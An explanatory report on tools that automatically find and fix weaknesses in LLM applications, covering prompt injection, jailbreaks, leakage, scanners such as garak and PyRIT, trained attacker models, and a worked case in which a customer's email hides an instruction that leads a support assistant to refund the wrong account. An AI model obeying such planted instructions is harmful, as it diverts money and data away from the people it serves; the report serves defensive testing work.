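# Automated detection and remediation of LLM vulnerabilities: what current tools can and cannot do

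## What is a vulnerability in a language model application, and what would it mean to fix one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies usually combine the model with code, instructions, data sources and often tools that it can operate. The resulting product is an LLM application, such as a chatbot on a bank's website, a program that summarises contracts or an assistant that answers mail. A vulnerability in an LLM application is a weakness that somebody can use to make it do harm, such as leaking a customer's address or paying money to the wrong person. Remediation is any change meant to remove the weakness or reduce the harm. A growing number of tools are meant to find and fix vulnerabilities automatically.

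The word "vulnerability" comes from computer security, where it has a narrower and a wider sense. The CVE program, which assigns reference numbers to publicly known flaws, defines it narrowly as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) quotes this definition, under which mitigation typically means changing code. Another NIST definition, reproduced in the guide from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of reported flaws, also includes weaknesses in a system's security procedures and internal controls. This wider sense suits LLM applications better because much of what goes wrong in them is not in the code.

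### The parts of an application

Suppose an online kitchen appliance shop has a support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and can issue refunds. Each morning an employee opens a web page, tells the assistant to work through the inbox, and reads on the same page what it has done.

The central component is the model, which the shop most likely rents from another company. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The shop's developers add a system prompt, standing instructions in ordinary language that explain the model's job and tone.

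Now a customer emails about a broken kettle. The surrounding code, which is conventional software, fetches the customer's order and the relevant page of the returns policy. Developers call this step retrieval, and the overall design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The code combines the system prompt, staff request, email and retrieved data into one long text and sends it to the model, which responds with a request to use a tool, in this case the refund function. The code pays the refund, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, which then writes the reply to the customer. An application in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools is called an agent. The shop may also install guardrails, which are filters outside the model that check inputs, outputs or actions while the application runs. For example, guardrails might search incoming emails for signs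 of attack or hold back any reply that contains a card number.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) represents the input to such a model as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data (documents, web pages, tool results or, in the shop, customers' emails). A well-behaved model follows the instructions in s and u and uses d only as information. Although the notation separates data from instructions, both reach the model through the same channel, and NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, traces many of the security problems of LLM applications to this fact. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends, but the marks are just more text in the input, and the model may ignore them.

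### Jailbreaks, injections and leaks

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, such as directions for making a weapon. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in, as a customer could in a shop's chat window. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model complies. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system, and the attack harms the tool's own user, as NIST notes indirect injection often does.

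OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose top-ten lists of security risks many developers work from, defines prompt injection more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP counts any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether it comes from an attacker or a legitimate user. This includes jailbreaks, and even an honest question that happens to trigger unintended behaviour. The narrower definition is more useful for judging repairs, because a filter that catches jailbreaks typed by users may do nothing about malicious instructions hidden in an email.

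Data leakage is the exposure of confidential information through the application, such as other customers' orders, the system prompt, or fragments of the model's training text. Extracting this information can take very little skill. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

The remaining term, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers applications that pass generated text to other components without checking it first, for instance in a web page, a database query or a system command. Anyone who can influence the model's input can influence its output, so OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and trust none of its output.

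The latest edition of the list, published in August (OWASP, 2026), ranks prompt injection first and improper output handling tenth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking relies on practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP concedes prompt injection would not make the list on raw incident counts alone, and that OWASP attributes this to security teams' efforts to defend against it. That explanation may be right, but the public count would be just as low if attackers had so far seldom used prompt injection.

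### Three ways the support assistant can fail

The shop's web page shows staff a summary of each email, and the code inserts the model's summary into the page unchanged. A customer writes an email that leads the model to include a snippet of JavaScript, which browsers execute, in its summary. The snippet then runs in the browser of the next employee who opens the page. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, is much older than language models. The model only delivers the hostile text, and the fault lies in the code that inserts it into the page. The usual fix is output encoding, in which the code rewrites every character that has a special meaning for browsers, so that the browser displays the snippet instead of running it.

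The assistant's refund tool has no limit on the amount, so one bad decision by the model can refund ten thousand pounds for a kettle. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes such failures of permission to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Its example is an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox but whose plug-in can also send messages, so a malicious email can make it search the inbox and forward private mail to the attacker. The shop could lose money even without an attacker if the model misread an order total. Capping refunds and requiring an employee to approve anything above the cap would fix this. OWASP recommends that the downstream system, here the payment software, enforce such limits instead of relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed.

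A vulnerability can also lie in the model's own behaviour. For example, an email about a late delivery may contain text that a human reader would not see, instructing the assistant to refund a different order to a different account. If the model follows the instruction, the shop loses money even though the code works as written and the refund may well be under the cap. A lower cap reduces the loss but does not stop the model from following the instructions in the next such email.

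### How programmers repair software

For flaws like the one in the web page, programmers have a settled routine:

1. A specification states what the program should do. Text that comes from a customer should appear on the page as text.
2. Someone produces a failure that others can reproduce. The tester can leave the model out entirely and feed the snippet straight to the page code, where it runs every time.
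3. A programmer locates the cause, in this case the line that inserts the summary without encoding it.
4. A patch changes that line.
5. A regression test feeds in the same snippet after the patch, and again after every later change to the program, alongside older tests that show whether the patch has broken anything else.

The missing refund limit goes through the same routine once the shop's managers have settled on a limit of, say, a hundred pounds. They have to do this first because VulDB's *Vulnerability*, the definition used by a commercial database of flaws, requires that someone can use the product in a way it "is not supposed to be" used. Somebody therefore has to have decided what is supposed to happen.

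The hidden instruction makes even the first step of the routine difficult. The specification cannot be that the assistant ignores requests in emails, because customers' emails consist of requests. The assistant should act on a customer's request for her own money back but not on a hidden request for someone else's, and the difference depends on who is entitled to ask for what. The standard is even vaguer for jailbreaks. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) remark in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* that what counts as an invalid response may be subjective. There is also no line of code to find at step three, because the behaviour comes from all the weights acting on all of the text.

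The comparison with older flaws matters most when developers try to fix prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. NIST sees a similar flaw in LLM applications, since in both cases the system treats hostile data as instructions. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately so that the database can never interpret it as a command. Developers can't enforce that separation inside a language model, because the model predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and Damianakis and Psounis describe a growing view that developers can contain it but are unlikely ever to eliminate it. There is also disagreement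 about whether such a flaw should still be called a bug.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Step two requires a failure that can be reproduced on demand, which is also difficult with language models. For each token of output, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the poisoned email has a 5% chance of triggering the fraudulent refund, a tester who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong.

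Developers can turn the randomness down. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output. In practice it often doesn't, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server that runs a model processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the chips add numbers. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the two outputs differ from that token on.

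Engineers had commonly blamed varying answers to the same input on parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got identical results each time, which is evidence against that explanation. Its remedy is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, which makes the model somewhat slower. A shop that rents its model over the internet cannot control how the server adds. Repeatable answers would also be of limited help, because an attacker can always change a word in the email and get a new answer.

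For these reasons, a passed test is weak evidence that a fix works. If an attack works in one run out of twenty and the shop installs a fix that does nothing, the attack will still fail in all ten of ten reruns about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

### What a tool could automate, and where a fix could go

A tool might take over any of four jobs: finding a vulnerability, locating its cause, fixing it and verifying the fix. Scanners do the finding by automatically sending many attacks to a target and reporting which ones succeeded. A scanner's evaluator decides whether each attack succeeded, using fixed rules or another language model, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts it counts as successful. Locating means working out whether the page code, the refund tool or the model is to blame. Fixing means producing the change itself. A tool that verifies should rerun the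 original attack many times and then try others, including adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to get past the particular defence. It should also check for over-refusal, the blocking or refusing of legitimate requests, because a fix could prevent injection by making an assistant reject every email. A system forms a closed loop when it finds a failure, produces a fix and tests the fix with no person in between.

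A fix can go into the code and permissions, into filters and prompts, or into the model's weights, and for the poisoned email, someone could make each of these fixes. In the code, the shop could adopt a rule that David C takes from a public exchange between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. When reading a customer's email, the assistant could then do only what that customer may do, so a refund on a stranger's order would fail even if the model fully followed the hidden paragraph's instructions. The rule would also reduce what the assistant can do by itself.

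Filters and prompts are quicker to change. The shop can add a guardrail that screens emails, or a system prompt instruction to distrust them, without changing the rest of the application. NIST cautions that attackers can also target the detection systems, which may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

Changing the weights means training the model further so that the model itself resists planted instructions. The company that makes the model usually does this, although some companies let customers fine-tune a copy by training it further on their own examples. New weights can change the assistant's answers to any email, including harmless ones, so the shop then has to retest the whole application.

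## How does an automated scanner look for vulnerabilities?

A scanner sends attacks to an application and evaluates the responses. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their open-source scanner, garak, to Nmap, an older program that sends packets of data to the machines on a network and analyses the replies. Garak sends prompts instead of packets.

### From attack to report

Brokman and colleagues examined four open-source scanners in 2024 and found the same basic design in all of them. Each scanner has a test suite made up of pairs of attackers and evaluators. The attacker produces prompts meant to cause one kind of failure, and the evaluator checks the responses for that failure. For example, a pair that tests for leaked system prompts might combine fifty requests to reveal the instructions with a rule that searches each reply for a sentence from the system prompt.

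A scan then runs as follows:

1. The operator specifies a target, which can be a bare model or a whole application, and chooses which pairs to run.
2. Each attacker takes its prompts from a file or has a language model write them.
3. The scanner sends the prompts to the target, often several times each, and records every response.
4. The evaluator labels each response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.
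5. The scanner adds up the labels and writes a report.

The headline figure in the report is usually the attack success rate. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define it as

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)), summed over i = 1 to N

where N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is an attack prompt, M(xᵢ) is the target's response to it, and E is the evaluator, a function that turns each prompt and response into a 0 or a 1. People often quote an ASR as though it were a property of the model alone. But if one evaluator counts 30 of 200 responses as successes and another counts 10 of the same 200, the ASR is 15% or 5%, and the model has done nothing different.

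Evaluators come in two main kinds. A rule-based evaluator looks for fixed words or patterns, such as the phrases models use when they refuse. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same response the same label. An LLM-based evaluator uses a language model to judge the response, which requires a model call each time but can handle unforeseen wording. Erez and colleagues count 82% of garak's built-in evaluators as rule-based. Some of the rules do more than match words. For example, models that write code sometimes refer to software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and publish malware under it, so one of garak's evaluators checks whether each package is in the public index.

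### Fixed libraries of attacks

The simplest attacker is a list of prompts prepared in advance, and most of garak consists of such lists. NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.15.0, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, calls an attack module a probe and an evaluator a detector. It lists probes for published jailbreaks, encoded instructions, invisible characters, requests for malware and the replay of training data, among others. Each probe specifies which detectors to run on its results. Optional modules called buffs alter the prompts before they reach the target, for instance by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.

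By default, garak sends each prompt ten times. This helps account for random variation in the model's output, but it can still miss an attack that rarely works.

CyberSecEval, Meta's scanner, applies the same approach to models that write code. According to Brokman and colleagues, one of its tests gives the model the ten lines before a known insecure passage and checks whether the model then writes the insecure code.

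A scanner with a fixed library of prompts needs no information about the target except how to reach it. The target is usually the only model that has to run, so trying 300 prompts ten times each takes 3,000 calls. The prompts also stay the same between scans, which makes it easier to see whether a change to the application made a difference.

Public prompts become less useful as tests over time. Derczynski and colleagues describe how developers fix the particular failures in a dataset, or how the dataset ends up in a model's training text. Scores then improve while less and less of the dataset resembles current attacks. A low attack success rate on an old prompt library may only show that the developers have seen the library.

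Garak can also generate new attack strings by optimisation. One method, GCG, searches for text that makes a model comply. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which the shop doesn't have for a rented model. A tester could compute the text on an open model and try it on the rented one, but it is unclear whether this is worth doing. Derczynski and colleagues call such attacks highly transferable, while Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoRed* that they generalise poorly from one model to another.

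### Attacks written for one application

A general library of attacks contains nothing about the details of a particular application, such as kettles, refunds or other customers' orders. To look for failures specific to an application, a scanner can give a language model a description of it and have the model write the attacks.

In the 2024 version of Giskard that Brokman and colleagues examined, the operator describes the target. Most of the tests that use a language model also need a list of requirements, which is either ready-made or written by a model from the description. A second model writes prompts meant to make the target break a requirement, and the evaluator receives the requirement along with the target's response. The report shows the evaluator's explanation next to each failure.

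The shop might describe its assistant as one that answers customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The first model could derive from this description that the assistant must not disclose one customer's order to another. The second model could then write a message from somebody who claims to be collecting a neighbour's parcel.

The list of requirements is the scan's specification, but a generated list is only a guess at what the shop wants. It may include a rule the managers don't care about, such as one against discussing competitors' kettles, and the report will then contain failures that nobody needs to fix. If the description leaves out the refund tool, the model is unlikely to write attacks on it. Someone at the shop should read the requirements before the scan starts.

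Promptfoo also has a model write attacks from a description of the application. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), from Dreadnode, which makes a rival tool, describes promptfoo as configuration-driven, meaning that the operator lists the tests and models in a structured text file and the program runs them. A development team can keep this file with the application's code and rerun the tests after every change. With Dreadnode's tool, the operator states an objective in ordinary language, and an agent sets up the attacks, runs them and reports on them.

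Generated attacks take more compute than stored ones, because a model has to write each prompt and usually another has to judge the response. They also differ from scan to scan. If the attack success rate falls from 12% to 8% after a fix, the fix may have worked, or the second batch of prompts may have been weaker. Saving the first batch and sending it again after the fix avoids this problem.

### Conversations steered by a score

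The attacks described so far can each consist of a single message. However, a person whose request is refused by a chatbot will usually try another approach, and Microsoft's toolkit PyRIT can automate these repeated attempts. Microsoft (2024) presented it as a way to take over routine work from its own testers and show them which areas needed closer attention.

The operator gives an attacker model an objective, such as getting the target to reveal its system prompt. The attacker model writes an opening message and the target replies. A scoring model judges whether the reply achieves the objective and whether the conversation should continue. If it should, the attacker model writes the next message based on the conversation so far, and the loop repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit.

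Brokman and colleagues found that PyRIT's scorers could return a yes or no, a rank from 1 to 5, or a number between 0 and 1. A graded score can help steer the attack, since a rise from 2 to 3 suggests that an approach is making progress even though it hasn't worked yet. The scorer's mistakes matter more than in a fixed library, because wrongly reporting a success ends the conversation before the attacker has found anything.

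According to *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, the page for a Talk Python interview about the toolkit, an operator can intervene in the loop to edit an attack before PyRIT sends it and to decide the final score.

PyRIT has changed a good deal since 2024. Microsoft's current documentation divides it into datasets of prompts, attacks, converters, targets, scorers and a memory that stores the conversations. A converter transforms a prompt, for example by rephrasing it or placing it in a Word document, and an operator can apply several in a row. According to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, version 1.0.0 arrived in July 2026, renamed several core concepts, dropped compatibility with older code and added techniques taken from garak. PyRIT also now has what its Microsoft home page calls a scenario framework, which packages attacks and datasets into standard runs over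 hundreds of objectives, so an operator can start without designing a campaign.

For a multi-turn attack, PyRIT needs an objective and a target that keeps track of the conversation. Each turn can take three model calls, one each to the attacker, the target and the scorer, so fifty objectives with a limit of ten turns could require up to 1,500 calls, 500 of them to the target. The scan can find failures that appear only after several messages. For example, a model may refuse a direct request but comply when the conversation leads up to it gradually.

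### Searching for attacks that differ from one another

A search that rewards only success tends to repeat whatever has already worked, so a developer may receive two hundred versions of one trick and learn about only one weakness. Quality-diversity search tries to prevent this by keeping the best attack in each of many categories instead of the best attacks overall. For the shop, the categories might combine a type of harm, such as a wrongful refund or a leaked address, with a style of approach, such as urgency or false authority. A new attack only has to beat the one already in its category, so even a mediocre attack is kept if its category is empty.

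Rainbow Teaming applies quality-diversity search to prompts by repeatedly rewriting a set of seed prompts. Diao and colleagues object that rewritten prompts stay close in meaning to their seeds. When they plotted the prompts by meaning, the output of several seed-based jailbreak methods largely overlapped with the seeds.

Their alternative, AutoRed, starts without seeds. It gives an attack model a description of a person and has the model write a harmful request from that person's point of view. Running every draft against several targets would be slow, so the researchers tested a small batch on six models and counted how many gave a harmful answer to each prompt. They used these counts to train a verifier that predicts a score from 0 to 6 from the prompt alone. High-scoring prompts go into the dataset, and low-scoring ones go back to the attack model for revision.

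The 820 prompts with the top score succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. The verifier had selected these prompts, so the figures don't measure how often a freshly written one works. In the same experiment, a seed-based method called ReNeLLM also did well against GPT-4o, succeeding 75% of the time, but it reached only 10% against Claude. The range of subjects that the attacks cover is a better argument for starting without seeds than these success rates.

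*PersonaTeaming* (2026) keeps seed prompts and uses personas to rewrite them. It reports a higher attack success rate than its baselines with no loss of diversity. It also lets human testers write their own personas. The shop's staff could write ones that a general dataset is unlikely to include, such as a courier who knows what an order number looks like or a regular customer who has learned which complaints lead to refunds.

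These methods need a set of categories or personas, and many attempts. AutoRed takes less compute to run with its verifier, but the verifier learned from the six models in the first batch, so it may underrate a prompt that would work only on the shop's assistant.

### Attackers trained to succeed

The attacker models described so far are instructed to attack, and their weights stay fixed during the scan. An operator can instead train a model for the job. An early example is a small module in garak built on GPT-2, a 2019 model that garak's developers fine-tuned on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot into failing. Derczynski and colleagues reported that the module drew toxic replies from OPT 6.7B in 26.7% of cases but from GPT-3.5 in 1.0%. They note that the training conversations were public and that model developers had used them to make models safer, so many targets had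 already learned from the same examples. Garak's documentation still describes the module as a prototype.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a collection of successful attacks. The attacker model tries an attack and receives a reward based on the result, and training makes higher-reward outputs more likely. In most earlier work, the reward came from a content-safety classifier, a model trained to recognise content such as abuse or criminal advice. Such a classifier would probably not flag an assistant that sends an address to a stranger, so the attacker would get no reward for finding such failures.

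*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifier with goals stated in ordinary language. For each goal, a large model writes specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a rubric for judging success. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, turns a combination of these into an attack. The target responds and a judge model applies the rubric. The attacker earns a low reward for output that contains no readable attack, slightly more for a readable attack that fails, and a high reward for an attack that succeeds. The researchers generated 36,220 training inputs this way.

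An attacker trained like this might learn to score well with its judge without causing real failures. The researchers therefore also tested it on goals left out of training and labeled the results with garak's detectors, which had not been used to compute the rewards. The trained models still succeeded more often than the untrained Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to new goals, although detectors make mistakes too, and the two target models had only eight and twelve billion parameters.

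The researchers also measured how similar the attacks for each goal were to one another. They converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaged the similarity over all pairs. A low average means the attacks read differently, but they may still exploit the same weakness.

Training the attacker takes a very large number of responses from the target and the hardware to update the attacker, but no access to the target's weights. A company with one assistant probably wouldn't pay for this, but one that sells models or scanners might. Once trained, the attacker can write each new attack for a goal in a single call.

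### A scan of the support assistant

Suppose the shop's developer starts with garak. She sets up a copy of the assistant with a test mailbox of twelve harmless emails and a dummy payment service. Garak can connect to any web service that returns text, so she writes a short configuration file with the address where the staff page sends its requests. Then she chooses four groups of probes, 300 prompts in all, and leaves the number of tries at ten.

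The scan makes 3,000 calls. The counts below are invented, but a real report could look much like this:

| Probe group | Prompts | Responses | Labelled successful | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in encoded text | 80 | 800 | 112 | 14.0% |
| Output that could attack or leak data through a web page | 40 | 400 | 20 | 5.0% |
| Published jailbreaks | 120 | 1,200 | 36 | 3.0% |
| Continuing an abusive sentence | 60 | 600 | 0 | 0.0% |
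| All | 300 | 3,000 | 168 | 5.6% |

Garak writes every prompt, response and label to one file, and only the 168 hits to another, called the hit log. It also produces a web page that lists the probes with the most hits first and can group the results by OWASP category. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, garak has calculated confidence intervals for its success rates since version 0.14.1. These intervals show how much a rate might vary by chance, but they cannot correct for an evaluator that labels refusals as successes.

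The overall figure of 5.6% is the least useful number in the table, because it would have been 7.0% for the same assistant if the developer had left out the last group. Derczynski and colleagues say that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be pointless, since every operator can configure the scan differently. The hit log is more useful because it shows the developer what the assistant wrote.

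The 20 hits in the second group suggest that the model can produce text that would be dangerous in a web page. They don't show whether the staff page would run it, because garak receives the reply directly, without a browser. The developer has to check the page's code to find out. The missing refund limit doesn't appear in the report. Derczynski and colleagues state that garak doesn't cover problems in the wider system, such as code execution or insufficient access controls.

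The scan has also not tested the poisoned email. All 3,000 attacks reached the assistant as staff requests, u in the notation C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, while the data, d, contained only the same twelve harmless emails. Derczynski and colleagues describe the encoded-instruction probe as a test for indirect injection. That label refers to the kind of text the probe sends, but in this scan the text still arrived through the staff page.

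The developer also couldn't test the email channel by pasting the hidden instruction into the staff page. An employee is entitled to ask for a refund on any order, so an assistant that obeys the instruction there is doing its job. The instruction is an attack only when it comes from a customer's email. A more advanced attacker wouldn't solve this. PyRIT could hold a ten-turn conversation through the staff page, or a model trained by reinforcement learning could write the messages, but they would still appear to come from an employee.

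To reach the email channel, the test has to put the attack in the mailbox and then behave like an ordinary employee. PyRIT's design allows for this. Microsoft's documentation explains that a target need not be a model: in what it calls a cross-domain prompt injection attack, PyRIT can send the prompt to a storage location that a later target reads. For the shop, the first target would be the test mailbox and the second the assistant. Each attempt would go like this:

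1. The test restores the mailbox and the payment records to their starting state, so that one attempt can't affect the next.
2. It delivers an email about a late parcel with a hidden instruction to refund someone else's order.
3. It sends the usual morning request to work through the inbox.
4. It checks the payment records for a refund to the wrong account.

The last step requires a different evaluator, because the assistant might pay the attacker and then report only that it has dealt with thirteen emails. An evaluator that reads only the reply would label it harmless. In the ASR formula, M(xᵢ) must now include what the assistant did as well as what it wrote. For example, if the developer tried 40 such emails ten times each and found 22 wrongful refunds, the ASR for this channel would be 5.5%.

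She would have to build some of this herself. The download page for Microsoft's *PyRIT* 1.2.1 lists connections to complete applications through web requests and an automated browser, as well as custom targets. The shop would still need to supply the code that delivers email to its test mailbox and the rule that recognises a wrongful refund. She could do much the same with garak, which accepts any Python function as a target. Her function would deliver each prompt as an email, start the morning run and return the payment records for a new detector to check.

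## Which tools exist, and how much of the work does each one do?

When garak finishes its scan, the shop's developer has a log of 168 hits. She still has to work out which component is at fault, change it and check that the change works. Many products are now marketed as automating some of these steps. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a directory's comparison last updated in November, covers ten open-source testing tools and six commercial platforms. Larger security companies such as Cisco and F5 also sell scanners together with their own guardrails.

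The table sorts these products by the four jobs. An entry means that a tool's documentation, its owner or a directory describes the tool as doing that job, but doesn't prove that the tool does it well. A dash means there is no such description, though the tool may still do the job. The last column counts only tools that save findings as repeatable tests or automatically retest fixes, because anyone can rerun a scanner by hand.

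| Tool and owner | Finding | Locating | Fixing | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak (NVIDIA), open | Yes | – | – | – |
| PyRIT (Microsoft), open | Yes | – | – | – |
| promptfoo (OpenAI), open core | Yes | Partly: scans code | – | Reruns tests after each change |
| Giskard, open library and paid Hub | Yes | – | Tasks for staff; guardrails | Keeps findings as regression tests |
| DeepTeam (Confident AI), open | Yes | – | Ready-made guardrails, separate from the scan | – |
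| A.I.G (Tencent), open | Yes | Partly: finds known flaws in AI infrastructure | – | – |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA), open | – | – | Runs guardrails | – |
| Mindgard | Yes | – | – | – |
| SPLX (Zscaler) | Yes | Partly: scans an agent's code | Drafts system prompts and guardrail policies | – |
| Gray Swan | Yes | – | Runs guardrails | – |
| Enkrypt AI (Anaconda) | Yes | Partly: scans tool servers | Drafts system prompts; runs guardrails | – |
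| Dreadnode (sale to CrowdStrike pending) | Yes | Partly: scans models and components | Reports; policy recommendations planned | – |
| Novee | Yes | – | Written advice | – |
| Cisco AI Defense | Yes | Partly: scans models and tool servers | Generates guardrails | – |
| Palo Alto Networks AI Red Teaming | Yes | – | Written advice, including guardrail settings | – |
| F5 AI Remediate, with AI Red Team | Yes | – | Generates guardrails, applied after approval | Retests the original attacks |
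| Fujitsu scanner and guardrails | Yes | – | Claims to generate and apply rules automatically | – |
| Red Hat AI (demonstration) | Yes, with garak | – | Guardrails | – |

### Scanners that stop at the report

Garak and PyRIT leave the developer to interpret their results. John-Mathews and Combessie (2026), in *Best AI agent red teaming tools in 2026*, write that neither tool has a pipeline for turning vulnerabilities into fixes. They work for Giskard, a competitor, but NVIDIA and Microsoft don't claim to offer such a pipeline in the documentation described above. Both tools are free to use and modify, garak under the Apache 2.0 licence and PyRIT under the MIT licence.

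Promptfoo's open-source code is MIT-licensed, and its free edition is limited to 10,000 probes a month, according to Agent Security Index. A team can rerun Promptfoo's tests to help check a fix, but has to write the fix itself.

Tencent's A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) covers more of the surrounding software. Besides attacking agents, it checks AI infrastructure for flaws with CVE numbers and scans MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. If the shop's assistant reached its order database through an MCP server, a scan of that server might find a flaw that no prompt to the assistant would reveal. The project warns users not to put A.I.G's web platform on the public internet, because the platform has no authentication.

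The table marks some tools as partial for locating because they offer scans like these. Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* lists static scanning, which examines code without running it, among promptfoo's functions. In SPLX's worked example, its Agentic Radar also reads code, in this case a customer support agent's, then reports which protections the code already contains and displays the system prompt. This helps a developer decide where to look, but it doesn't trace a particular wrongful refund back to the page code, the refund tool or the model. No product in the table clearly offers to do that.

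DeepTeam combines a scanner with seven ready-made guardrails in one Python package. John-Mathews and Combessie note that the guardrails are separate from the evaluation pipeline, so the developer has to match findings to guardrails. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for running guardrails, does no scanning. Cisco has connected AI Defense to it, so developers can use Cisco's protection with the toolkit.

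Giskard's own product can turn each finding into a regression test, a guardrail and a task for a named employee, according to John-Mathews and Combessie. The task may be the most useful of the three for a missing refund limit, since somebody at the shop has to choose the limit and change the payment software. The free library doesn't include the company's enterprise features, which require Giskard Hub.

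### What vendors mean by remediation

Novee uses an agent to attack LLM applications. It produces an assessment with guidance on remediation, according to Help Net Security's *Novee introduces autonomous AI red teaming to hunt LLM vulnerabilities*. Developers still have to make every change themselves.

Palo Alto Networks gives more specific advice. In its *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment*, the scan report matches each category of risk to a guardrail setting, so if a prompt injection succeeds, the report recommends turning on protection against prompt injection. It also ranks other measures by effectiveness and ease of implementation. The user has to create the recommended security profile and attach it to the application manually, although the company describes the feature as closing the gap between assessment and mitigation.

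SPLX produces a draft that the developer can use directly. The steps in SPLX's *Prompt Hardening* are as follows:

1. The developer selects the probes whose failures she wants to address. The platform shows the failure rate for each.
2. She pastes in the application's current system prompt.
3. The platform writes a hardened version and lists its changes, such as a stronger instruction never to recommend competitors.
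4. She copies the new prompt into her application.
5. She returns to the platform and marks the change as applied, which she cannot undo.

When a user marks the prompt as installed, the platform doesn't verify that she installed it or test whether the original attacks now fail. She would have to run the probes again to find out whether they do. SPLX's *Dynamic Remediation* data sheet nevertheless promises to "Remediate Vulnerabilities Instantly", and Zscaler (2025) advertised real-time remediation when it announced its purchase of SPLX. The platform may well write a prompt in minutes, but under the documented procedure the user has to install it.

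The company's other remediation function turns results into guardrail settings. SPLX's *Policy Generator* describes the output as a template that the user can later apply to a new or existing policy. According to SPLX's *Zscaler AI Guard*, the template for Zscaler's own guardrail includes only probes that have completed a run and have a corresponding policy rule. A finding without a rule can't contribute to the policy, however serious it is. A guardrail is more likely to have a rule for leaked card numbers than for a refund to the wrong customer.

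Enkrypt AI has a similar function, *Generate a guardrail and policy for risk mitigation based on summary*, that developers can call from their own code. It takes the results of a scan and returns a system prompt with guidelines for the risks found. Developers could install the prompt automatically, but they would have to write the code for that themselves and decide when to trust the result.

Cisco's and F5's products generate the guardrails themselves. Cisco says that AI Defense tests a model against more than 200 subcategories of threat and then generates guardrails specific to that model. F5 says that AI Remediate builds guardrails from the scanner's most important findings, repeats the original attacks against them and refines them to reduce false alarms. A person then reviews the result, can edit it, and has to approve it before it takes effect. F5 claims that this cuts the work from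 weeks to hours.

This is the most complete sequence in the table. The approval step means it is not a closed loop. That is probably an advantage for the shop, because an employee would immediately reject a guardrail that blocked every email containing the word "refund". F5 says its tests also check that legitimate traffic gets through, but it does not state on the product page how many harmless messages it uses or how it chooses them.

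Fujitsu makes the strongest claim to automation. *LLM Vulnerability scanner and guardrails*, the entry for its product in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes a scanner that covers more than 7,700 vulnerabilities and guardrails that apply rules generated from the scanner's findings. The product came out of joint research with Ben-Gurion University, and according to the entry, even non-experts can use it to operate generative AI securely. Taken literally, the description means that no person is needed between finding a vulnerability and fixing it. But the entry doesn't describe a retest, which a closed loop also needs. The OECD neither vets nor endorses tools in the catalogue, and nobody has yet submitted a use case for this one.

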